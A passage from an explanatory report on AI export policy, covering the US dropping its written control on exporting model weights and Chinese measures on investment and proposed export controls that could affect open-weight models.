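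In November 2026 the government dropped the Diffusion Rule's written control on exporting model weights altogether, as part of its rule on renting chips (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Commerce can presumably still send a company a private letter, as it did for Fable.

### China's side

China's government has more direct power over the next generation of open weights, because Chinese companies publish the best ones. White reports that in April 2026 the government ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and told several developers to refuse American investment unless they had official approval. Losing that investment could slow developers that need to pay for chips, so a measure meant to keep technology in China may also have lengthened Chinese companies' lag.

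In October China proposed new export controls that could reach its open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of these models, not that it intends to do so now. If it did, governments and companies that had adopted Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington would depend on Beijing for newer ones. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines what this would mean for countries that want to control their own AI. People could keep using K3 and every other model already published, but small groups would have to wait for an American or European developer to release something better.
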